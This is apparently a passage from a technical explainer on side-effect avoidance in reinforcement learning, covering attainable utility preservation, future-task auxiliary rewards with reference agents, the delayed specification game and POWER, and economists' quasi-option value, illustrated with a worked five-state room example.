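The benefit also shrank when the agent faced more varied levels. With a new level in every episode, AUP with the default encoder reduced the side-effect score from 5.04 to 3.93, but reward fell from 32.1 to 26.1. With a 16-output encoder, the score fell by 22%, to 3.95, and reward was nearly unchanged at 32.0. This 22% reduction is probably the better guide to how AUP would perform in a level the agent hasn't trained on.

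### What the learned values leave out

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* also proves a result about the exact penalty. Suppose an agent can get from one state to another and back with certainty, in at most k steps each way. For any reward between 0 and 1 per step, the optimal values of the two states then differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

States A and M in the five-state room are one step apart, so their values differ by at most 1 when γ = 0.9. Breaking the vase can change a value by 10. SafeLife uses a discount factor of 0.97, so a change that takes one step to undo can shift a value by at most 1, and one that takes ten steps to undo can shift it by at most about 8.8. An irreversible change can shift it by up to 33.3.

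The proof sets a maximum penalty for a reversible change but no minimum for an irreversible one, so it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that AUP penalizes actions in proportion to how irreversible they are. For example, an auxiliary reward for D gives the broken vase a smaller penalty than the detour.

The proof also assumes optimal Q-values, but the SafeLife agent uses estimates learned over a million training steps. Errors in these estimates push the agent towards inaction, because the no-op always has a penalty of 0, while the absolute value turns an error in either direction about a harmless action into a positive penalty.

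The agent has no perfect model of the game either, so it can't run the nine-step rollouts that Turner and colleagues used in the small grids. Instead, it compares each action with a single no-op, like the model-free agent that interfered with the off-switch. The convergence theorem applies only to tables of Q-values, so it doesn't cover this training method.

The SafeLife results therefore support the practical method more than the theory behind it. A penalty learned without any information about green cells led agents to disturb fewer of them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suspect that this works because destroying a pattern lowers the optimal value of many rewards. They didn't measure those values, so the correlation between the values of different goals remains a hypothesis.

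Turner later added a warning to the post that it is a mistake to treat rewards as specifying an agent's goals. In his view, rewards shape what a network learns during training. An agent trained with the AUP penalty may therefore have learned habits that spare green cells, without weighing the loss of other options when it acts. Even when the results were new, he remained somewhat pessimistic about applying impact penalties directly to artificial general intelligence.

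### Later tests

In October 2020, the Partnership on AI, which developed SafeLife, opened a public leaderboard for it (Wainwright, 2020, *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*). The baseline agents were PPO and DQN. Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments* listed AUP and relative reachability among the ideas entrants could try.

Two later tests went back to small grids. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* compares a fixed λ with one that rises after a harmful step and falls after a harmless one, in a world where the amount of fragile wildlife changes with the seasons. At about the same rate of harmful steps, the agent with the adjustable λ earned somewhat more reward. But adjusting λ requires feedback on which steps were harmful, which AUP was meant to work without.

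Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested a case where the designer wants the agent to break something. Their grid is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal quickly. It learns Q-values for randomly imagined rewards and receives the losses-only penalty from the previous section, with a stepwise baseline.

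Their learning rule never lets a Q-value decrease. This can work in a deterministic grid, but when outcomes are random, the agent would keep only the value of the best outcome it has seen. In the five-state room, it would treat glue that works half the time as if it always worked.

With an empty vat in the way, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to over 99%. With a person inside, an agent without the penalty rescued them 99% of the time, but only because the vat stood on the agent's shortest route. The penalty reduced the rescue rate to 0.3%. Saving the person required an irreversible change that the specified reward didn't include, so the penalized agent treated it like any other side effect.

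Tong and colleagues solved this by adding a reward for actions that improve the other person's position, as judged by the same imagined rewards. The agent then rescued the person in over 99% of episodes. In a layout with several vats, however, adding the penalty to this reward didn't save more vats. About 52% stayed whole with the penalty and 56% without it.

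## Rewarding the ability to complete future tasks

Turner and colleagues justified attainable utility preservation by pointing to goals the designer might set later, but they didn't derive their penalty from that idea. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues derive an extra reward from the prospect of another task in the same environment. If an agent breaks a vase while carrying a box, it can't later put flowers in the vase, but this wouldn't matter if nobody would ever use the room again. Krakovna said on AXRP that relative reachability had seemed intuitive but somewhat ad hoc, and that she was reassured when this new starting point led to almost the same measure.

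### From a next task to an extra reward

The model has a current task with a known reward and a future task that the agent doesn't know yet. The environment doesn't reset between them, so the future task begins in whatever state the agent leaves behind. Each possible future task i asks the agent to reach one goal state, pays 1 on arrival and then ends. If Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps that the best policy takes from state s to that goal, the future task is worth

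Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^(Nᵢ(s))]

This is reachability again, with the task's own discount factor γ. Krakovna and colleagues also read γ as the chance that the current task continues for another step. The task therefore stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the future task begins. If F(i) is the probability of future task i, the agent receives this auxiliary reward at each step, on top of its task reward:

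λ(1 − γ) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s), summing over the future tasks i

In a terminal state, the current task is certainly over, so the factor 1 − γ becomes 1. Krakovna and colleagues use a uniform prior, so every state is equally likely to be the goal. Over a run, the discounted weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1. The total auxiliary reward is therefore λ times a weighted average of what the agent could have gone on to achieve, and it never exceeds λ.

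In the five-state room, an agent in A is 0 steps from A, 1 step from M and C, and 2 steps from B and D. With γ = 0.9, the average future task is worth

(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.81) / 5 = 0.884

The average is 0.868 in M, 0.819 in B and only 0.38 in C or D, where the agent can no longer reach three of the five goals. Adding the auxiliary reward to the vase task gives

short route: 9 + 0.430λ

detour: 8.1 + 0.830λ

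The agent spares the vase when λ is above 2.25. In the omelette task, the agent gets 0.884λ for staying in A, so it breaks the eggs when λ is below 19.8.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues worried that an agent would never use eggs for breakfast in case someone wanted a cake later. In the calculation, the agent gains 9 and loses 0.454λ by breaking the eggs, so it leaves them unbroken only if the designer sets λ very high.

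Another reviewer argued that a robot in a museum would need a separate future task for each statue, and that a reward for reversibility covers unforeseen damage more easily. But each goal is a complete state of the museum. If every statue can be whole or broken, any given statue is whole in half of the states, so breaking it makes half the goals unreachable. A reversibility reward is the special case in which the only possible future task is to restore the starting state. The uniform prior gives that task a weight of only 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states.

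The reviewers also questioned the restriction to tasks that give a single reward for reaching a state. Krakovna and colleagues reply that many complex tasks break down into such goals. For example, an agent that keeps two vases whole can still do a task that needs both. This reply is less convincing for a task such as keeping a pond stocked with fish, because an agent that can reach a state once may not be able to maintain it.

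### A formal definition of interference

This reward gives the agent a reason to save any option that would otherwise disappear, such as the sushi that a human is about to eat. Krakovna and colleagues use this problem to define interference precisely. Their definition needs a baseline policy π′, which represents what happens by default, such as always taking a no-op. They set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward. If W_π(s₀) is the expected discounted total that policy π then earns from the starting state, the auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive when some policy π satisfies

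W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

An agent without a task should therefore have nothing to gain by departing from the default.

Their example has two states. Action a moves from x₀ to x₁, action b stays in x₀, and no action leads back from x₁. The baseline policy always takes a. To illustrate, suppose the sushi is uneaten in x₀ and eaten in x₁. Action a then means letting the human eat, and action b means holding the plate out of reach.

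In x₀, the agent has already reached the goal x₀ and is one step from x₁, so the average future task is worth F(0) + γF(1). In x₁, it can complete only the task of being in x₁, so the average is F(1). Holding the plate is therefore better whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

With γ = 0.9, the agent interferes unless "eaten" is at least ten times as likely as "uneaten" to be a goal. Under the uniform prior, it earns 0.95λ by holding the plate forever but only 0.545λ by letting the human eat.

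The definition of interference also covers departures from the default that harm nobody. If the agent in the five-state room started in B with nothing to do, it would earn 0.819λ by staying there and 0.876λ by walking to A, which is closer to the other states. The agent would therefore walk to A, and the definition counts that as interference.

AXRP host Daniel Filan pointed out that the definition specifies which policy should be best when there is no task, but not how to rank the others. An auxiliary reward of zero everywhere satisfies it. When the agent has to cross the restaurant, it must leave the baseline policy, and the definition doesn't require ranking a route that avoids the sushi above one that knocks it off the belt. Krakovna agreed that this was a gap and called the definition the best precise one she had found so far.

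### Waiting for a reference agent

To remove the interference incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that follows the baseline policy from the starting state for as long as the real agent has been acting. When the future task begins, both agents head for the goal from their current states. Whichever arrives first waits, and the real agent gets its reward only when both are there. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the real agent gets no reward for that task.

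If N is the real agent's travel time and N′ the reference agent's, the future task is now worth

E[γ^(max(N, N′))]

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, rewrite the term inside the expectation as a product:

γ^(N′) × γ^(max(N − N′, 0))

The first factor gives more weight to goals that the reference agent can reach quickly, so losing access to a nearby goal reduces the reward more than losing access to a distant one. The second factor shrinks as the real agent falls further behind the reference agent.

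Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the interference incentive in deterministic environments. The agent always has to wait for the reference agent, so its value for any goal at any time can't exceed γ^(N′). An agent that follows the baseline policy is in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets exactly γ^(N′) for every goal, and no other policy can do better at any step.

In the sushi example, the reference agent is in x₁ from the first step on and can never return to x₀. Holding the plate now earns only 0.5λ, because saving the sushi brings no reward and the agent is one step further from the "eaten" goal. Letting the human eat still earns 0.545λ.

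The waiting rule also connects this reward to relative reachability. In a deterministic environment,

γ^(max(N, N′)) = γ^(N′) − max(γ^(N′) − γ^N, 0)

The last term is the discounted relative reachability penalty for that goal. The term before it depends only on the reference agent, so the real agent can't change it. Rewarding future tasks therefore creates the same incentives as penalizing lost reachability relative to the inaction baseline.

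The five-state room confirms this. The reference agent stays in A, where the average is 0.884.

| State | Average future task, no reference agent | Average with reference agent | Loss compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0 |
| M | 0.868 | 0.830 | 0.054 |
| B | 0.819 | 0.781 | 0.103 |
| C or D | 0.380 | 0.342 | 0.542 |

The losses at B and C are the discounted relative reachability penalties from before. The agent still avoids breaking the vase when λ is above 2.25, but the threshold below which it makes the omelette falls from 19.8 to 18.5. The reference agent makes little difference because nothing in this room changes by itself.

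The proof leaves out terminal states. If the agent can end the current task, it can do so while both agents can still reach the sushi, and then collect the higher value at once. This gives it an incentive to hurry even without a task reward. The term for the reference agent also no longer cancels, because it depends on when the task ends.

The reference agent also doesn't follow from the original argument. A designer who planned to assign future tasks with probabilities F would do better if the agent saved the sushi. Saving it is wrong because somebody else wants to eat it, and the prior over the designer's future tasks doesn't include other people's wishes. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) put those wishes directly into the reward. When their agent finishes, it receives a reward based on the expected returns of others who may act afterwards. In one version,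 each return counts only up to its value from the starting state, so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

### Random outcomes and disastrous defaults

The theorem doesn't extend to environments with random outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a human who has a 10% chance of entering the room and knocking over a vase. The agent should let this happen, but it should not break the vase itself if the human doesn't enter.

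The formula treats the two agents' random outcomes as independent. Ignoring discounting, if the real agent does nothing, its vase and the reference agent's vase each survive with probability 0.9. The probability that both agents can complete a task that needs the vase is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the real agent guards its vase, this probability rises to 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere.

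Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving both agents the same random seed, so that the human enters for both or for neither. Guarding the vase and doing nothing then both give 0.9, while breaking it gives 0. This is possible in a simulator, but it is unclear how to do it in the real world, where the agent would have to know whether the human would have come in.

Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, give an example in which a second AI system will destroy most of the world unless the agent stops it. The reference agent does nothing and ends up where it can reach almost no goals, so the auxiliary reward falls to about zero whatever the real agent does. Even if the real agent prevents the disaster, it can then do other damage while losing almost no auxiliary reward. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline must have the same flaw in a deterministic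 environment, because it is equivalent to the future task reward there.

Schimpf and Fluri also point out that the agent has to simulate the reference agent from the beginning, so errors build up for longer than with a stepwise baseline. Krakovna shares part of this concern, and said on AXRP that the longer an agent has been acting, the less relevant it is to compare against a world in which it never acted.

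### An open door

Despite these problems, Krakovna and colleagues run the baseline from the start because of the open door, the example that turned them against the stepwise baseline. The model by Krakovna and colleagues has six states:

- at home, with the door closed and the vase whole
- outside, with the door open and the vase still whole
- outside, with the door open and the vase broken by the wind
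- outside, with the door closed and the vase whole
- at the shop, with the vase broken
- at the shop, with the vase whole

Opening the door, closing it and walking to the shop take one step each. With a reward of 1 for arriving at the shop and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent gets 0.81 if it leaves the door open and 0.729 if it closes it, a difference of 0.081.

With a stepwise baseline, the agent receives the same penalty for the vase on both routes, so it leaves the door open however large λ is.

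The reference agent, by contrast, stays at home with the vase. The model ends at the shop, so we need to add a way back to calculate the future-task reward. Suppose that one step takes the agent home if it closed the door, or back to the open door and the broken vase if it didn't, and that it can walk to the shop again from there. It can then reach all six states if the vase is whole, but only two if the vase is broken. At the shop, the average future task is worth 0.771 if the vase is whole and 0.27 if it is broken. After discounting, closing the door earns 0.403λ more future-task reward, so the agent closes it when λ is above 0.2.

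### When the agent should undo its own effects

Closing the door and putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt are both offsetting, but the designer doesn't want the vase put back. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect being undone is part of the objective, which is true of saving the vase but not of opening the door.

They rely on the task reward to express this difference. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step in which the vase is off the belt, instead of a single reward for removing it. With γ = 0.9, an agent that puts the vase back loses 9 in discounted task reward from the next step on. Putting it back can change the future-task reward over the same period by at most 0.9λ, so offsetting can't be worthwhile for any λ below 10.

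Lindner and colleagues explain why a designer may fail to write such a reward. People usually want a task done because of its consequences, but the reward is often only for completing it. Nobody can list every consequence of a complicated task, so most of them earn no reward, and the penalty gives the agent a reason to undo them. Filan gave the example of an agent that finds a cure for cancer. The cured patients live longer and do things that wouldn't have happened if the agent had done nothing.

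Lindner and colleagues' causal rule would protect the cured patients, because it requires the agent to leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal. But Filan gives another example, in which an agent sets up a nuclear power plant that causes pollution. The designer wants the agent to clean up the pollution, but the rule would require the agent to leave it alone, because it follows from the finished plant just as the patients' longer lives follow from the cure. Krakovna thought that distinguishing the two cases might require information about human preferences.

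Naiff and Goel instead consider when the offsetting happens. Offsetting soon after an action is often useful, as with the door, while undoing an old change may harm people who have since made plans around it. They suggest that the agent choose a plan for a fixed number of steps and compare it with doing nothing for equally long. The agent could then close the door within that period but would have no reason to reverse what it did long ago. The comparison would not include any damage that appears after the period ends, and the agent could still put the vase back on the belt if it did so quickly. Naiff and Goel accept some unwanted offsetting because they expect it to do less harm over a short period.

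### Results for sushi, vases, boxes and coins

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in five grid worlds. Two of them, Sushi and Box, come from the relative reachability experiments, except that interfering with the sushi now requires a longer route. In Vase, unlike in the earlier conveyor-belt test, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and the agent can walk around it.

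The two Soko-coin worlds adapt the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent has to collect two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in the way. It can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes to places where it can't retrieve them. Each coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the task itself requires irreversible changes.

The exact agents used Q-learning and estimated the auxiliary reward from a sample of ten possible future tasks. Other agents used a neural network called a universal value function approximator, which estimates the value of getting from a starting state to a goal state. The network learned from a store of 100 states the agent had visited. The results below are averages per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, with 10 random seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the network agents.

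| Auxiliary reward | Sushi: interference | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects | Two coins: side effects | Three coins: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, network, no reference agent | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
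| Future tasks, network, with reference agent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The coin worlds give the clearest evidence against rewarding reversibility alone. Collecting the first coin makes the starting state unreachable, so the agent has no reversibility reward left to protect and pushes the boxes wherever is fastest. The exact future-task agent goes around them because some of its possible goals involve moving a box. The reversibility agent's score of 0 in Sushi, however, is the artifact described earlier, caused by the moving belt.

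Sushi is the only one of these worlds where something changes without the agent acting, so it is the only test of the reference agent. Adding the reference agent reduced interference from 1 to 0 for the exact agent and from 0.64 to 0.05 for the network agent. These results agree with the theorem, but they come from one small deterministic world.

Krakovna and colleagues chose λ more realistically than in their earlier experiments, where they had picked the value with the best hidden score. This time they tried eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest one at which the agent still earned its full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the network agents. A designer can apply this rule without knowing the true reward. In the five-state room, the designer would choose a λ just below 18.5 for the omelette task and just below 92 for the vase task, and the agent would behave as intended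 in both. But the rule requires several training runs, and outside a simulator the agent could do real damage during the runs with a low λ.

The network made the method feasible with three coins, where the exact version ran out of memory, but it made the agent less reliable. In Vase, the network agent still caused 12% of the side effects that an agent with no auxiliary reward caused. The figure was 22% in Box, 27% with two coins and 35% with three.

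## Acting before the true reward is revealed

The future-task reward takes the current task as given and treats only the next one as uncertain. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, instead describe an agent that doesn't yet know the true reward for its current task. The designer reveals that reward later, but it applies from the first step. Such an agent needs no separate penalty for side effects, because maximizing expected return already discourages it from breaking a vase that it may soon learn matters.

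### The delayed specification game

The formal model is an assistance game, in which an AI assistant has to maximize a reward that only its designer knows. The assistant starts with a probability distribution D over the rewards the designer might have in mind. Both the assistant and the designer see the state of the environment. At each step, the designer either does nothing or announces the whole true reward function, and the announcement doesn't change the environment.

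Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli call this a delayed specification game. The true reward is announced at a random step t, which doesn't depend on the assistant's actions. Before then, the assistant can't learn more about the reward. Afterwards, it follows an optimal policy for that reward. The only thing left to choose is its policy before the announcement, called the prefix policy.

A ride-service driver without a passenger is in a similar position. The driver doesn't know where the next trip will start, but can move to a spot close to many likely passengers.

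Unlike the repeated game Turner and colleagues used to motivate attainable utility preservation (AUP), this game has a single correction, which is complete and always right.

### Expected reward against POWER

The value of a waiting position depends on what the agent could do from there under each possible reward. The measure for this is POWER, which comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019):

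POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_R(s) − R(s)], averaging over rewards R drawn from D

Here V_R(s) is the optimal value of state s for reward R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current step's reward, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front rescales the result so that a state from which the agent can get a reward of 1 at every later step has a POWER of 1.

Let R̄(s) be the mean reward of state s under D. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli prove that the expected return of a prefix policy, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

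(1 − γ) E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ)]

The proof splits the return at step t, when the true reward is revealed. Before step t, the agent's behavior can't depend on the true reward, so only the mean reward matters. From step t on, the agent acts optimally for the revealed reward, so its expected return from then on is the average optimal value of its state at step t. The best prefix policy therefore balances the mean reward collected before step t against POWER at the state reached at step t.

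In some cases there is no trade-off between mean reward and POWER. If every state has the same mean reward, as when D draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, the agent should maximize only POWER. It should maximize only the mean reward R̄ if every state has the same POWER, or in the limit where the announcement never comes and nobody corrects the agent.

### A fixed chance of revelation gives an ordinary MDP

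A game with a hidden reward is a partially observable MDP. Solving these is PSPACE-hard in general, while ordinary MDPs can be solved efficiently. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli show that the hidden reward doesn't cause this difficulty if the probability p of the reward being announced is the same at each step. The waiting time then has a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/p. A designer who expects to correct the agent after about 20 steps, and knows nothing more about the timing, can set p = 0.05, because the geometric distribution assumes the least about the timing beyond its mean. The distribution is also memoryless, which means that the time the agent has already waited doesn't change its prospects, so its best action depends only on its current state.

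The announcement can first come after the agent's first move. The agent is still waiting after step i with probability (1 − p)ⁱ, and in that case it collects R̄(sᵢ). With probability (1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹p, the announcement comes exactly at step i, and the agent collects the average optimal value V_D(sᵢ) from there. Its expected return is

R̄(s₀) + Σ γⁱ[(1 − p)ⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + (1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹p V_D(sᵢ)], summing over i = 1, 2, 3, …

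Taking out a common factor turns the sum into

(1/(1 − p)) Σ ((1 − p)γ)ⁱ [(1 − p)R̄(sᵢ) + pV_D(sᵢ)]

This is the return in an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions, apart from a positive multiplier and a term for s₀ that no policy can change. The new MDP has

reward R′(s) = (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV_D(s)

discount (1 − p)γ

The discount is lower because the waiting period may end at any step. An optimal policy for this MDP is an optimal prefix policy.

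Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli describe the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues as approximately a special case of the delayed specification game, with D uniform over rewards that give 1 in a single state. The match is only approximate because D determines both what the agent should do now and what it may have to do later. Under this uniform D, every state has the same mean reward, so the agent would have no current task. Krakovna and colleagues add a current task separately and weight it with a free parameter λ.

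### When to break the vase, take the detour or wait

Suppose that the goal in the five-state room pays 1 per step as before, and that the designer is equally likely to gain or lose 1 for every step in which the vase is whole. The two possibilities cancel, so the mean reward is the specified reward of the vase task. With γ = 0.9, the states have these values:

| State | Mean reward | V if a whole vase gains 1 | V if a whole vase loses 1 | Average V | POWER |
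|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 18.1 | 8 | 13.05 | 1.45 |
| M | 0 | 19 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 1.40 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 5.58 | 12.79 | 1.31 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

An agent in B that learns the designer dislikes the vase has to walk back through M and A to break it, so that value is only 5.58. An agent in C gets 10 whichever reward is revealed.

Some stationary policy is optimal, so the agent has three serious candidates: break the vase and stay in C, take the detour and stay in B, or wait in A. The other policies only spend extra time in M or D, where R′ is lower. The expected returns are

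break: 9

detour: 11.34p + 0.81(1 − p)(1 + 11.79p)/(0.1 + 0.9p)

wait: 11.745p/(0.1 + 0.9p)

Setting the first two equal gives 0.729p² + 1.971p = 0.1, so p ≈ 0.050. Setting the last two equal gives 0.729p² − 2.079p + 0.9 = 0, whose only root below 1 is p ≈ 0.532. One value of p from each range shows the pattern:

| p | Average wait for the announcement | Break | Detour | Wait in A | Best choice |
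|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 steps | 9 | 8.54 | 1.99 | break |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 9 | 10.04 | 8.39 | detour |
| 0.7 | 1.4 steps | 9 | 11.02 | 11.26 | wait |

When the probability of the announcement at each step is below 0.05, the agent breaks the vase to reach the goal one step sooner, because the chance to act on the news is too distant to matter. Above 0.05, it protects the vase but continues its task. Above 0.53, it stops working, since A is one step from the broken vase and two from the goal with the vase whole, and the news will probably come in a step or two. Doing nothing is the best policy here, though a designer would see the same behavior from an agent whose λ is too high.

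### A penalty weight of p/(1 − p)

Dividing R′ by 1 − p and subtracting a term for a comparison policy leaves the optimal prefix policies unchanged and gives the reward a more familiar form:

R̄(sᵢ) − (p/(1 − p)) × (E[V_D(s′ᵢ)] − V_D(sᵢ))

where s′ᵢ is the state the comparison policy would have reached by step i. With inaction as the comparison, this looks like a specified reward minus a penalty for lost attainable utility. In the five-state room, s′ᵢ is always A, so the bracket is 0.26 in B and 3.05 in C. At p = 0.2 the weight is 0.25. The agent then loses 0.065 per step in B and 0.76 in C, out of a mean reward of 1 in both.

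In this form, the weight depends only on how soon the correction will come, because D accounts for doubts about the specified reward. The weight passes 1 when p is 0.5. Raising p also lowers the discount, so the designer can't adjust the weight on its own, as they can with λ.

The approach also differs from AUP in other ways. Its comparison policy runs from the start, while AUP's is applied at each step, and it rewards gains in attainable utility, which AUP penalizes. AUP's auxiliary rewards need not relate to the task, whereas the mean of D must equal the current expected reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli write that they "have not derived any existing approaches as solutions" to the game, and that choosing a baseline and deciding whether to penalize gains still depend more on judgment than on theory.

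In this form, the baseline doesn't affect which policy is best, because the term for s′ᵢ is the same whatever the agent does. Any other comparison policy would lead to the same best policy. The game therefore provides none of the protection against interference that Krakovna and colleagues got from their reference agent. An agent in the sushi restaurant would still save the dish from the human if the rewards in D made that worthwhile.

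### Scores on rewards the agent never saw

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli used the game to evaluate AUP in two of AUP's earlier gridworlds, Options, which contains a crate, and Damage, which contains a pacing human. They trained one agent on the specified reward alone and another with the AUP penalty, using 20 random auxiliary rewards, λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.996. Reaching the goal no longer ended the episode. Each agent acted for 10 steps and then received a correction. Its score on a held-out reward function was the reward it had earned by then under that function, plus the optimal value of the state it had reached.

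The first test used 1,000 held-out rewards, each of which gave every state an independent random number between 0 and 1. The second used the designer's hidden reward from the earlier AUP experiments, and the third used the negative of that reward. The figures below are the AUP agent's score minus the other agent's.

| Held-out reward | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random: share of draws on which AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
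| Random: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Designer's hidden reward | 472 | 495 |
| Negated hidden reward | −2 | −20 |

At this discount, a reward between 0 and 1 per step adds up to at most 250, so a mean advantage of 15.59 in Options is noticeable but modest. In Damage, AUP won no more often than chance would predict, and its positive mean advantage there comes from a few rewards on which it won by a lot. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli don't know why the two worlds differ.

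The large differences on the hidden reward are unsurprising, because AUP's designers built it to pass these two tests. The negated reward is more informative. It penalizes the agent for being at the goal and rewards it for the side effect, so the AUP agent spent 10 steps avoiding something that turned out to be desirable. It lost very little reward by doing so, because it could still cause the side effect after the correction, whereas the other agent could not undo the side effect when it turned out to be bad.

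The experiment was also meant to show that the score reliably detects side effects, but in Damage it does so clearly only when the held-out reward explicitly includes the side effect. The AUP agent spares the human and the other agent doesn't, yet their scores under random rewards barely differ. The results also don't show how close AUP comes to the best possible prefix policy, because the only comparison with an unpenalized agent doesn't include that policy.

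Another run, without the absolute value in the AUP penalty, produced the same policies and scores. This result is hard to interpret because the modified formula, as printed, rewards the agent for losing attainable utility and penalizes it for gaining some, which should make pushing the crate into the corner more attractive.

### Quasi-option value

Economists studied the value of waiting for information before an irreversible choice long before this game. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered development that permanently damages the environment and concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent. Claude Henry published a related result the same year, known as the irreversibility effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) explain that a rational agent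 who expects more information before later choices will take a less irreversible position today, and they report strong support for this in the choices of experimental subjects.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model with two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now, which commits it for good, or preserve it and decide again in the second period, after learning the benefits of each use. Let X be the second-period benefit of preserved land and Y that of developed land. Preserving the land now leads to an expected second-period benefit of E[max(X, Y)]. A planner who ignored the coming information and used averages would count only max(E[X], E[Y]). The quasi-option value is the difference:

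E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y])

It is never negative, because choosing after seeing the benefits can't do worse on average than choosing before. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion.

The same calculation applies to the five-state room. Suppose the announcement is certain to come after the first step. Breaking the vase at once returns 9. An agent that waits one step in A and then hears the true reward gets 0.9 × 13.05 = 11.745, while one that waits but ignores the announcement gets 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The quasi-option value of waiting is therefore 11.745 − 8.1 = 3.645, which is enough to make waiting better than breaking the vase at once. In C the corresponding difference is 0, because staying at the goal is best under both rewards.

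Economists also use a measure developed by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, the value of being able to postpone an investment instead of having to make it now or never. Fisher argues that this measure is equivalent to quasi-option value. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes this, and the vase example supports the objection. An agent free to postpone gets 11.745, and one that must choose without the information gets 9, so the option to postpone is worth 2.745, compared with a quasi-option value of 3.645. Fisher's derivation cancels terms that are equal only if both agents make the same first move, but here one waits while the other breaks the vase. The gap of 0.9 is the value lost by reaching the goal a step later. Traeger (2014) similarly describes quasi-option value as the value of learning if one preserves, and the Dixit–Pindyck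 value as the net value of preserving when one can learn.

### Information has to come first

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and notes that it requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) has a similar condition for a commitment that the decision maker can later revise. The chance to revise adds value only if information that arrives in the meantime leads to a better result than keeping the original choice.

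Chowdhury and colleagues proved a version of this in 2026 for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Their planner can make plans that branch, with later actions depending on what the agent observes. They show that branching improves a plan only if, before the irreversible outcome, the agent observes something that changes its best next actions. If the agent either has already fallen through the ice or is safe and has learned nothing else, a fixed sequence of actions does equally well.

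They contrast the ice with two doors, one of which is locked at random. Either door, if unlocked, leads to the goal in 10 steps, and a wrong guess adds 8, so guessing takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked takes 2 steps, for a total of 12. With a perfect simulator, branching raised the success rate in this task from 59% to 87%. In four tasks where the irreversible failure came without warning, removing branching from the full method lowered the success rate by only 1 to 4 percentage points.

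The agent at the doors can go and look at the switch, but the agent in the delayed specification game can't make the announcement come sooner. The game therefore leaves out a common kind of waiting, in which the agent delays its choice to learn more about the reward. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) studies a choice between two rewards when the agent has to estimate the value of one from noisy observations. Delay is often optimal if the two are hard to tell apart and the penalty for waiting is small. When the quality of the observations depends on the agent's position, the agent can also do better by approaching the uncertain reward to observe it more clearly, even if that reward currently looks somewhat worse. An agent that could ask its designer about the vase would have similar reasons to use a few steps to ask.

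### The distribution the designer has to supply

A designer can estimate p from how often people review the agent's work, but D is harder to get. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge this and suggest that existing side-effect methods produce prefix policies that are "reasonably insensitive" to D, though they leave theoretical support for this claim to future work.

The best policy can be very sensitive to D. In the five-state room, suppose the probability that the designer gains from a whole vase is 55% instead of 50%. The detour then has at least as high a mean return as breaking the vase, even if the announcement never comes. Information can only make the detour better, and it adds nothing once the vase is broken, so the agent has no reason to break it at any p. If the probability is 40%, the agent should break the vase whenever p is below about 0.30, which is six times the threshold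 at 50%.

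## Limits on lost task reward and on which features may change

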